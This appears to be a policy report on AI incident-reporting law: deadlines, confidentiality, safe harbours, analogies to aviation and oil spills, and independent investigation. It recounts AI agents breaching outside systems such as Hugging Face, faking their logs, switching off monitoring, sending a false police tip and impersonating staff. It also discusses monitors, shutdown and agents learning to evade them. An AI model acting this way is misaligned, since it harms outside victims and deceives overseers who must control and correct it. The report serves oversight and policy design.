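Applied to the events of 2026, the proposal would require separate short reports on the wiki takeover, the visa applications and the false police tip. Each might state the date, the model, which limit the agent crossed, whether it reached anyone outside the company and whether the activity had stopped. The Hugging Face breach and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July would need full reports if the law added intrusions into outsiders' systems to the narrow categories. Today's categories would probably leave out all four. Companies could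 report blocked attempts as a periodic count and describe only new methods.

The short form answers the objection about burden fairly well, since a company could complete it in an hour or two and leave its engineers to deal with the problem. It also makes vague terms less damaging, because a company that wrongly decides an event does not need a full report will still have told the state about it, and officials can ask for more detail.

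The scheme does less to solve the problem of volume. Shortening 26,000 reports doesn't reduce their number, so routine blocked attempts have to be kept out of the individual reports. The scheme also depends on officials recognising a serious incident from a few lines. An early report on the Hugging Face breach might have said only that test agents had reached the internet through a flaw in a proxy server, which sounds much less alarming than hundreds of agents attacking another company.

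Officials would therefore need the power to demand a full report after reading a short one, a power Arnold and Llerena also recommend. They would also need staff with the technical knowledge to use that power. Companies would have to update a short report when they learned that the event was worse than they had thought. SB 53 provides only that a developer "may" file an amended report.

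## Report deadlines, confidentiality and protection from penalties

A reporting law has to specify how quickly a company must report an incident, who may read the report, and whether anyone can use it against the company. Short deadlines and wide circulation help others act on a warning, but they can also make a company more guarded about what it writes.

### Deadlines and what starts them

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
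|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| California and New York, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |
| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
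| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' part in it that day, and the breach was reportable under all three sets of rules, OpenAI's reports would have been due by 19 July in New York, 21 July under the Code and 31 July in California. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' part on 21 July.

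The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter as much as the deadline's length. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that New York's 72 hours can start when a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company there cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California's statute, in the copy at Counsel Stack, refers only to "discovering the critical safety incident" and doesn't specify whether that means seeing the event or concluding that it fits the definition.

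If engineers find on 1 March that an agent has switched off its monitoring, and the company's lawyers decide on 20 March that this was reportable deception, the report would probably be due in New York by 4 March. In California, it would be due by 16 March on one reading and 4 April on the other.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require harm that has already happened. If an agent took control of a hospital's ventilators but nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have to give a warning within 24 hours only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. The warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects incident reports.

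The European deadlines give a company five times as long to report a death as to report a failure of critical infrastructure. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should first decide which actions a report is meant to prompt, then set its deadline and contents accordingly. On that reasoning, the Code's shorter deadline for infrastructure failures is defensible. A disrupted power grid may need help at once, and the same fault could soon hit another operator, whereas people investigating a death mostly need an accurate account.

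Other industries often have less time to report incidents. US banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). The regulators have promised to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of the regulators' own systems, but only in an unenforceable memo. India allows six hours for reporting cyber incidents, a deadline Healey considers especially onerous.

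A company can't explain much about an incident within six hours, or even 72. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study by Wei and Heim of reporting in nine US industries, suggests requiring companies to report severe incidents in phases. They would first send a prompt notice that lets officials decide whether to respond, then add details as they investigate. A short deadline is much easier to meet when the first notice doesn't have to be complete.

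### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the model was interacting with randomly selected websites as part of an automated test. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, stopped the test and added a further check for future tests. It told the police on 7 October.

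The police therefore heard about the tip after 81 days. Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 days, and another nine passed between discovery and notification.

The tip hurt nobody and fits none of California's four categories, so no state deadline applied. If the state deadlines had applied, Anthropic would have had until 13 October under California's 15-day limit. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 1 October, six days before Anthropic contacted the police. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but a deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the reporting part. Even a one-hour limit would have left the police uninformed for 72 days.

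Such a deadline may even slightly reward slow detection, since a company can avoid starting the clock by not looking for incidents. Another Anthropic incident had the same pattern of slow discovery and fast response. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

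A legislature could count the reporting deadline from the day a careful company would have found the incident. US health-privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI would remove the incentive to avoid looking for incidents, but a regulator would have to prove what a careful developer would have noticed, and the industry has no settled standard for that yet.

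A duty to review records at fixed intervals would be easier to check. If Anthropic had searched the transcripts of its web tests every month, and the search had worked, it would have found the police tip by 18 August at the latest. A large developer can run such searches. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage sweep that found four cases of models reaching the open internet. That is about one case in every 120 million transcripts, so a random sample of a million would almost certainly have included none. A useful rule would have to specify which records a company must search and how thoroughly, and smaller developers would need a lighter version.

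### What a report contains and who reads it

California's form has no questions about which model was involved, who was harmed or whether the danger is over. A developer could include these facts in its short description but does not have to.

Companies report much more under the EU Code of Practice. Besides the chain of events and the company's response, the first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the model, and the evidence that the model played a part. The company also recommends what the AI Office should do. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds the root-cause analysis and any related patterns the company has found, which can include near misses.

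In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The statute does not mention sharing reports with other developers, who could check their own systems for the same fault, or with the people an incident harmed.

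New York's financial regulator will have similar freedom to share reports with other government bodies. Gluck notes that the act lists factors for it to weigh, including the severity of the incident and any continuing risk, and tells it to consider sending reports to the state's attorney general. The regulator that collects the reports also writes rules for the industry, and the attorney general can sue.

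Californians cannot obtain the reports through a public-records request. They will instead get an annual summary of anonymised and combined information, which the Office of Emergency Services must send to the governor and the Legislature. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Other developers will probably learn very little from the summaries. They cover only critical safety incidents, so the Hugging Face breach need not appear in the first one. They also come out only once a year, so a fault reported in January 2027 might not reach the public until January 2028. Anonymity is also hard to preserve because there are so few large developers. If the office wrote that a developer's test agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models, readers would know which company it meant. To hide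 the company's identity, the office would have to leave out most of the details that other developers could learn from.

### Why candour is risky for the company

Companies can learn a lot from each other's incident reports. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review uncovered the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Without that review, the affected organisations might never have learned who had entered their systems.

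The same information can also help a plaintiff. When California sued OpenAI in November, the complaint cited OpenAI's own account of how often it had lost control of its agents. Competitors that saw this will word their own reports more carefully.

The details in an incident report that are most useful to other developers are often the most damaging to the company that reports them. Suppose a developer writes that its monitoring raised an alarm in May, that an engineer dismissed it as a false positive, and that nobody reviewed the decision for six weeks. Other developers would learn to check how they handle such alarms, but a court could read the same account as an admission of negligence. The company could avoid that risk by writing only that it "identified opportunities to improve monitoring", but other developers would learn nothing from that.

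Fear of litigation can affect how a company investigates an incident as well as what it reports. Wei and Heim cite research on companies that deliberately keep fewer records because they expect opponents to use those records in court. The company's own engineers then lack the information too, and no later change in the reporting rules can recover it.

Wei and Heim distinguish between incident reporting for learning, which aims to prevent future failures, and reporting for accountability, which aims to hold someone responsible for past ones. They found that few systems are designed for both, because these purposes call for opposite choices. Protecting the people who report helps with learning, but accountability requires that authorities have names, evidence and the power to punish. They suggest running separate systems so that frank reports made for learning do not go directly to enforcement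 authorities.

### Forms of protection and their costs

Confidentiality is the mildest protection. It spares a company bad publicity and keeps others from copying attack methods, but it also prevents the public from comparing developers, and a victim may never find out that a report exists. California's public-records exemption does not in itself prevent the attorney general or an injured party from using a report as evidence.

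A law can go further and restrict how courts use a report. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a US federal law of 2022, courts may not admit a company's report as evidence or order the company to hand over documents it created solely to prepare the report. The Act does not protect other records. If the same rule applied to AI incidents and an AI agent destroyed a business's files, the business could not use the developer's report as evidence, but it could still demand the agent's logs and the engineers' messages from that week.

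This is a reasonable compromise, though victims lose something. A report may explain in two pages what an outside expert would need months to reconstruct from logs, and a small business may not be able to afford an expert. If the protection also covered the logs, victims could lose otherwise sound claims, and companies would have an incentive to send the state anything they wanted to keep out of court.

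Safe harbours reduce or remove a penalty for companies that report promptly and meet other conditions. Let *F* be the penalty for the underlying fault, *p* the chance that the authorities find out without a report, and *s* the share of the penalty that the safe harbour removes. A company that doesn't report expects to pay *pF*, and one that reports pays (1 − *s*)*F*. Reporting is cheaper only if *s* is greater than 1 − *p*. If the authorities have a 10% chance of finding out, the safe harbour has to remove more than 90% of the penalty.

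Suppose the law also makes reporting a duty and adds a second penalty, as large as the first, for concealing the incident. The average penalty for staying silent is then 2*pF, so a reduction of just over 80% is enough to make reporting the better choice. If better inspections also raised the chance of discovery to 40%, a reduction of a little over 20% would be enough, so a state that is better at finding hidden incidents needs to offer less leniency.

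These sums leave out lawsuits and lost customers. Waiving a $1 million fine will not persuade a company to report an incident if it expects $20 million in private claims. Waiving those claims too might bring in more reports, but victims would then bear their own losses. A better-targeted safe harbour would reduce the public penalty but not compensation, and would exclude deliberate violations and companies that fail to fix the fault.

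### Experience in other industries

All six of the industries below combine compulsory and voluntary reporting.

| Industry in the US | Compulsory reports | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Airlines report accidents and certain other events | Pilots and other staff report mistakes and hazards to NASA |
| Railways | Railway companies report accidents | Staff at participating companies report close calls to NASA |
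| Hospitals | Hospitals report severe events in states that require it | Hospitals share safety data with specialist organisations |
| Medicines | Manufacturers report serious unexpected side effects | Doctors and patients report suspected side effects |
| Automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators report crashes | Carmakers pool safety data through the nonprofit MITRE |
| Cybersecurity | Companies report qualifying breaches to various agencies | Companies share threat information with each other and the government |

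In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at other airlines. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme, then handed its operation to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

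NASA removes names from the reports before it shares them. The FAA can still record a violation it learns about from another source, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they knew or should have known about it.

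Wei and Heim describe the system as the gold standard of voluntary reporting and say it has received more than two million reports. Nobody can calculate from this total how often mistakes occur, because it doesn't show what share of them pilots report. But the reports have revealed hazards that no other source did. The public loses little from the immunity because it never covers accidents, which airlines must report separately.

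The Federal Railroad Administration copied the FAA's scheme and also asked NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they considered it ineffective. A trusted recipient for reports was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. The FAA had also consulted the aviation industry early in the design, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions.

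Compulsory reporting of medical errors by US hospitals has missed most of the events it was meant to catch. In *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department estimated that 12% of harmful events met a state's criteria for a report, but that hospitals reported only 1%. Most of the events that hospitals failed to report were also missing from their internal systems, mainly because staff had not identified them, as Anthropic at first failed to notice the police tip, rather than because hospitals had hidden them.

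Protection might increase reporting of the events that staff do recognise. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. The physicians were only stating their intentions, and they had an obvious interest in the answer. A 2005 federal law gives hospitals such a privilege for safety information they voluntarily share with approved organisations, but the state duties still apply.

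*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. US manufacturers must report serious unexpected reactions within 15 days, but they depend largely on voluntary reports from doctors and patients to learn of them. AI developers depend in the same way on reports from the businesses that deploy their models.

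By contrast, one study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, through a largely voluntary system. A pilot who hits a goose has usually done nothing wrong, and the aircraft may carry visible damage, whereas a doctor who suspects a side effect is often unsure of the cause and may have prescribed the drug. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that voluntary reporting works best when events are obvious and embarrass nobody. Escapes by AI agents are often hard to spot and embarrassing.

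**Automated vehicles.** In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its first figures for driver assistance, published in 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. The regulator warned against using the numbers to rank manufacturers, partly because Teslas transmit crash data automatically, while other manufacturers may not hear about a crash unless somebody complains. Better detection therefore helped make Tesla look the most dangerous. An AI developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts could likewise look worse than one that searches fewer, so published counts should include how much each company searched.

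A short incident description can leave out important facts, as a report on an automated vehicle did. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet, but the company's first reports to the regulator omitted the dragging. A company could make the same kind of omission on California's AI incident form.

The regulator required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day until 2025, when it extended the deadline to five days. The longer deadline gives companies more time to establish the facts but delays any urgent warning.

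Compulsory reporting seems to have reduced harm in cybersecurity. Kesari (2023), as summarised by Wei and Heim, estimated that state laws requiring companies to report breaches to the attorney general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key too. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

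Federal rules already lead to duplicate reporting. Healey counts 22 agencies with reporting requirements and 13 separate forms, and only three of the agencies accept a form designed by another. An engineer who has to describe the same attack several times has less time to stop it. AI reporting could have the same problem, since a developer may soon have to report one incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each with its own deadline. The provisions that let developers satisfy a state's requirements by meeting an equivalent federal standard could prevent some of this duplication, but only if the federal government adopts such a standard.

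Since 2015, voluntary sharing of information about cyber threats has relied on legal protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. That law is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The federal government has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to which AI developers and others can submit newly discovered software flaws and information about model behaviour. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in a July policy brief that companies will hesitate to contribute if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or antitrust claims.

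This experience suggests that reports of serious harm from AI should be compulsory, and that near misses and mistakes should have a separate, protected channel. An agency that can punish developers should not run that second channel. Several bills in Congress have proposed voluntary reporting of AI incidents to NIST, which is not a regulator and could have roughly the same role that NASA has in aviation.

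The aviation model would need some changes. Its immunity appeals to pilots because they might otherwise lose their licences. AI engineers have no licences to lose and are more likely to worry about their jobs, while their employers worry about lawsuits and competitors. Keeping a frontier developer anonymous would also be almost impossible, because there are only a handful of them, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. A protected channel for AI could therefore publish the technical fault and the remedy immediately, but withhold identifying details until the company had fixed the problem.

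### The November 2026 advice on liability

In November the White House's AI task force advised federal agencies to be more lenient about cyber incidents for at least the next 12 months. News reports differ on which companies would benefit. Shorouk News, citing a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, said the advice was meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. If so, the task force had changed its approach, since in October it had warned developers of unspecified consequences for failing to report.

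The task force's 13 November statement is about organisations that suffer AI-powered attacks. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes its reference to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". This describes a company whose defences AI has made inadequate, not a developer whose own agent has escaped. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, reads the statement the same way.

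CNA also reports that on 12 November the task force discussed ways for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences and, as a separate item, national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The advice therefore covers organisations that are attacked, including AI companies, but does not excuse developers for harm that their models cause. If the Hugging Face breach happened again, the leniency would apply to Hugging Face and not to OpenAI.

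The task force argues that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing", and that older standards for acting against companies may be outdated. Uren agrees that punishing a victim for security that was adequate a year ago would be perverse, but would prefer a policy that also pushes organisations to adapt. Customers whose data is stolen have less reason to welcome leniency, since a company that expects it may take longer to improve its defences.

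The advice offers weak protection because it only encourages agencies to hold back and doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Its duration is also a problem, since a company that reports an attack in October 2027 cannot be sure that an agency won't use its account to open a case a few months later. Leniency that applies whether or not an organisation reports removes one reason to stay silent, but it adds no incentive to report. It would encourage reporting more if it depended on a prompt report, as it does for pilots.

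Even so, reports from victims could help with escapes that developers' own monitoring misses, a problem that deadlines for developers don't solve. When attacked organisations come forward quickly, as Hugging Face did, developers can learn about these escapes, and the time limit for their own reports starts sooner.

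## Containing, investigating and correcting an incident

Besides telling the authorities about an incident, someone has to stop the agents, save the evidence, warn the people affected, find the cause and fix it. Developers do most of this work, and US law leaves nearly all of it to their discretion. European law requires more investigation and record-keeping, but it also lets developers investigate themselves.

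### The ten federal practices

The US government's fullest account of how to respond well to an incident is the voluntary guidance that defined control incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and it groups ten practices into five stages. Some parts of each stage would leave records that an inspector could check, while others depend on judgment.

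| Stage | Key practices | An inspector could check | Depends on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Dates and results of drills, a named contact, a written risk assessment | Whether the controls suit the model's abilities |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Whether the monitors were running and when someone last tested them | How unusual an action must be to raise an alarm |
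| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Stopping the activity | Whether the required logs exist and are complete | Which similar agents to pause |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | An after-action report and the results of tests on the repaired controls | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | When the company sent each notice and what it contained | How much detail is safe to publish |

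A company can meet a checkable duty without getting much better at handling incidents. It could run the same easy drill every year, or write an after-action report that covers every required heading but misses the incident's cause. A named contact is useful only if somebody answers, but an inspector can test that by calling at night.

The guidance lets some of the practices depend on how severe an incident is, but leaves a common severity score for future work. Until that score exists, a statute requiring these practices would need its own definition of the incidents that call for a full response.

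### Preparing for an incident and stopping it

California requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but it does not require drills. The federal guidance recommends drills, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and a review by independent auditors. According to National Law Review, the guidance also advises companies to assess the risks before a training run or test and to start only if senior leaders accept them. One assessment can cover several runs. An inspector could confirm that an executive signed the assessment, but would find it much harder to show that the executive should have refused.

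The developer can usually stop its own agents fastest, because it controls the computers they run on. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance recommends deciding in advance when to shut agents down, including when a monitoring system fails or is tampered with. Some shutdowns may have to be automatic. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can react. An automatic shutdown will sometimes interrupt harmless work, which matters little in a test but could be dangerous if a hospital relied on the agent.

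The three state laws don't require a developer to stop an agent, though California's November recommendations would let the state order this. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but that does little about an unreleased model being tested. A duty to shut down an agent also helps little if the developer hasn't noticed the problem. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI's agents hacked through several systems over two months before they reached Hugging Face, and nobody realised what they were doing.

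### Keeping the evidence

Stopping an incident can destroy the evidence of what caused it. If engineers delete a compromised test environment and rebuild it, investigators may never learn how the agents got out. The guidance therefore advises companies to preserve the model's weights, saved versions from earlier in training, the environment and its logs, including records of actions the safeguards blocked. The logs should be hard to alter, because OpenAI's agents faked some of their logs.

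The guidance limits its advice on preserving data to whatever the investigation needs. That is sensible for limiting storage costs, but the company has to decide what matters before anyone knows the cause. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. An inspector could then check a company's archive against that list.

California's incident provisions set no retention period for an agent's logs. General US law requires a company to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a company that hasn't noticed an incident won't expect a lawsuit over it. The EU Code of Practice calls for signatories to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but this too helps only after someone has identified the incident. A useful rule would also have to cover routine logs.

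Organisations typically keep routine logs for 90 days, the Mitiga executive says in TechRadar. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached the government health portal, six days before a 90-day limit would have erased the logs from the day of the breach. Google took roughly four months to confirm that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, by which time a victim with the same limit would have lost the records from the day of the break-in. OpenAI apparently needed about seven months to find one unauthorised upload. A one-year minimum for keeping logs would have covered all of these delays.

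Storing logs for a year costs money and can conflict with privacy law, because an agent's records may contain customers' messages. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the guidance with their data-minimisation duties before an incident. A law could begin with logs from training and testing, which contain much less customer data and come from the settings where many of the 2026 incidents occurred.

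### Warning the people affected

Victims need an early warning, partly because the developer's logs show only which commands its agent sent, and the victim's logs are needed to see what those commands did. A TechRadar contributor counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that about half reached an outside party.

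The federal guidance advises developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. It also recommends sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams. US law requires such notice only in limited cases, mainly breaches of personal data.

A duty to notify victims would be fairly easy to define. It could apply whenever an agent entered a system without permission, changed or deleted someone's data, or submitted false information. This would cover Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, but not the thousands of ordinary websites that agents visit. An inspector could compare the date of the notice with the date the victim first appears in the developer's records.

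Reasons to delay a public announcement, such as an unrepaired flaw, rarely justify not telling the victim privately. The private notice can be short. A message such as "An agent from our company used this account on your system on 18 July" would let the recipient save its logs and change its passwords.

Customers could ask for stronger rights in their contracts. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that an AI vendor's contract might not mention cooperation with a forensic investigation. But contracts protect only those who sign them, and an escaped agent may damage a business that has never dealt with the developer. Government advice for businesses that use agents, such as the international guidance CISA (2026) released in May, has also focused on adopting them safely.

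### Independent investigation

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was the most thorough outside investigation of an AI incident so far, but OpenAI controlled its scope. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI allowed three researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine only the week of the attack and to spend only a few days in its offices. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months, but in less depth than the researchers' 91-page report. The public therefore has no independent account of the earlier weeks, when an alert developer might have prevented the attack.

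According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already called in July for companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators can't tell from logs alone whether the agent would have done something worse or whether a particular part of its training was responsible. They should therefore be able to analyse the training data and run the models involved, so that they can repeat the incident under different conditions.

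GovAI would make independent investigation compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither the Californian nor the European rules do so.

GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution, which means identifying which agent took an action and who was running it. The public learned whose agents had attacked Hugging Face only when OpenAI said so. If an agent's connections to outside systems carried a label naming its operator, a victim would know whom to contact. The label would have to come from software that the agent could not change, since an agent that fakes its logs might also remove the label.

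Developers have three serious objections to compulsory investigation.

METR's proposal would give outside investigators access to a model's weights and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The investigators could work on the company's own computers and take no copies, as auditors often do. They would still learn a lot, so they would need strict limits on taking jobs with competitors.

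National Law Review recommends that companies have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, because legal privilege may then keep the findings out of court. It may also keep them from regulators and victims. A statute could avoid much of this conflict between privilege and disclosure by requiring a factual after-action report and letting the company put its legal analysis in a separate document.

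**Staff time.** An investigation takes time from the engineers who understand the failed system. Suppose a full inquiry occupies six investigators for three months. Fully investigating 80 incidents a year, about the number of times OpenAI said it lost control of its agents in testing, would take 120 full-time investigators. Investigating only the worst four would take six. The number of staff needed therefore depends mostly on the threshold for a full inquiry, and a short internal review would be enough for most events.

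Few people outside the developers have the expertise to interpret the records of a thousand agents. METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to analyze the records because reading everything by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time available, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The team found the model unreliable for this work and was not confident it would have noticed if the model had lied. METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis.

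This problem weakens the case for quick inquiries by small teams more than it weakens the case for independent inquiries. A developer that investigates itself has just as many logs to read and may use the same model to read them. The October guidance suggests that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check the analysis. An outside body with access to several developers' models could do this cross-checking more easily than one company.

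### Correcting the fault and sharing the lesson

According to National Law Review's summary of the guidance, a developer should rebuild the affected systems from trusted copies and confirm that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting its agents. The guidance also suggests replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. An inspector could ask for the result, but a pass shows only that the controls can catch the same sequence of actions, and an agent may find another route.

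Changing the model is harder than repairing the software around it. If a developer trains a model to stop doing whatever the monitors caught, the model may learn to evade the monitors and keep the underlying behaviour. For incidents that happen during training, the guidance advises developers to choose a remedy that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. There is no settled method for this yet, so a law could reasonably require a company to explain its remedy, but not to use a particular one.

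GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix each failure, and then checking whether they carried out the plan. The EU Code's regular updates cover part of this, but California's reporting law has no comparable step. A follow-up visit six months later would cost little, and inspectors could identify companies that had moved their engineers to the next product without making the repairs they promised.

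No law requires developers to routinely share what they learn from an incident with each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how much they use this agreement.

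Smaller organisations have sometimes been more open. In October 2026, agents that the evaluation company Trajectory Labs was testing searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day in November, as Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory disclosed a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

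Neely attributes this openness to each side being certain that the other would publish. That is a good argument for voluntary disclosure when both parties understand what happened and can explain it. It doesn't apply when the victim never finds out about the incident or can't tell an AI agent from any other intruder.

### The aviation model: a separate investigator

In the United States, air accidents are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not regulate or punish airlines. Its investigators can demand evidence and let the airline and the manufacturer contribute technical experts but not lawyers. The board then publishes its view of the probable cause and recommends changes.

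The law bars the use of the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Injured people can still sue and use the underlying facts, including factual reports by the board's investigators. The rule keeps the board from becoming an expert witness for one side and gives companies somewhat less reason to fight its conclusions.

The board's independence from the regulator also lets it criticise the regulator. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that, after the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people, the board blamed the Federal Aviation Administration for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and for failing to act on earlier recommendations. An agency that had reviewed a developer's safety framework might find it hard to be as frank about its own part in an AI incident.

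The NTSB cannot make anyone follow its advice. It has recommended a type of aircraft-location receiver since 2008, and WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) reported in February that the equipment was still not standard. The inquiry into the 2025 collision also took about a year, and an AI developer may replace its model more than once in that time. An AI board would need to publish preliminary findings within weeks, as the NTSB usually does, and another authority would have to check whether companies acted on them.

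The US government has tried a weaker version for cybersecurity. Starting in 2022, a federal Cyber Safety Review Board examined major attacks, but it had no power to subpoena evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Senator Edward Markey has since proposed a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, it would have subpoena power but no regulatory role, would publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* adds that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties introduced a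 bill in November to create a cyber and AI review board. Congress has not passed either bill.

Markey's board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, including break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not a false police tip or an agent that made unauthorised payments without hacking anything. An earlier plan, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), classes frontier AI as "security-critical", like aviation and nuclear power, but its compulsory regime would begin after deployment and so would not cover failures in testing.

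For now, most officials who can compel evidence work in law enforcement. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, and later sued the company.

### The oil-spill model: capacity arranged in advance

When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the barge meant to carry clean-up equipment was out of service. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires oil tankers operating in US waters to have an approved plan for a worst-case spill. The tanker's owner must secure the necessary people and equipment in advance, by contract or other approved means. The plan must name a person with full authority to start the clean-up, and the crew must take part in drills, some of them unannounced.

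Most shipowners pay specialist companies that keep clean-up boats and crews ready for many customers, so they don't each need to buy their own fleet. The law thus created steady demand for shared capacity without requiring the government to run it.

A similar AI law could require each large developer to name an official who can halt a training run at any hour, to sign a contract with independent investigators, and to agree on confidentiality terms before an incident. The Hugging Face inquiry shows the value of settling terms early, because OpenAI had complete control over access when it negotiated. An inspector could read the contract and call an unannounced drill.

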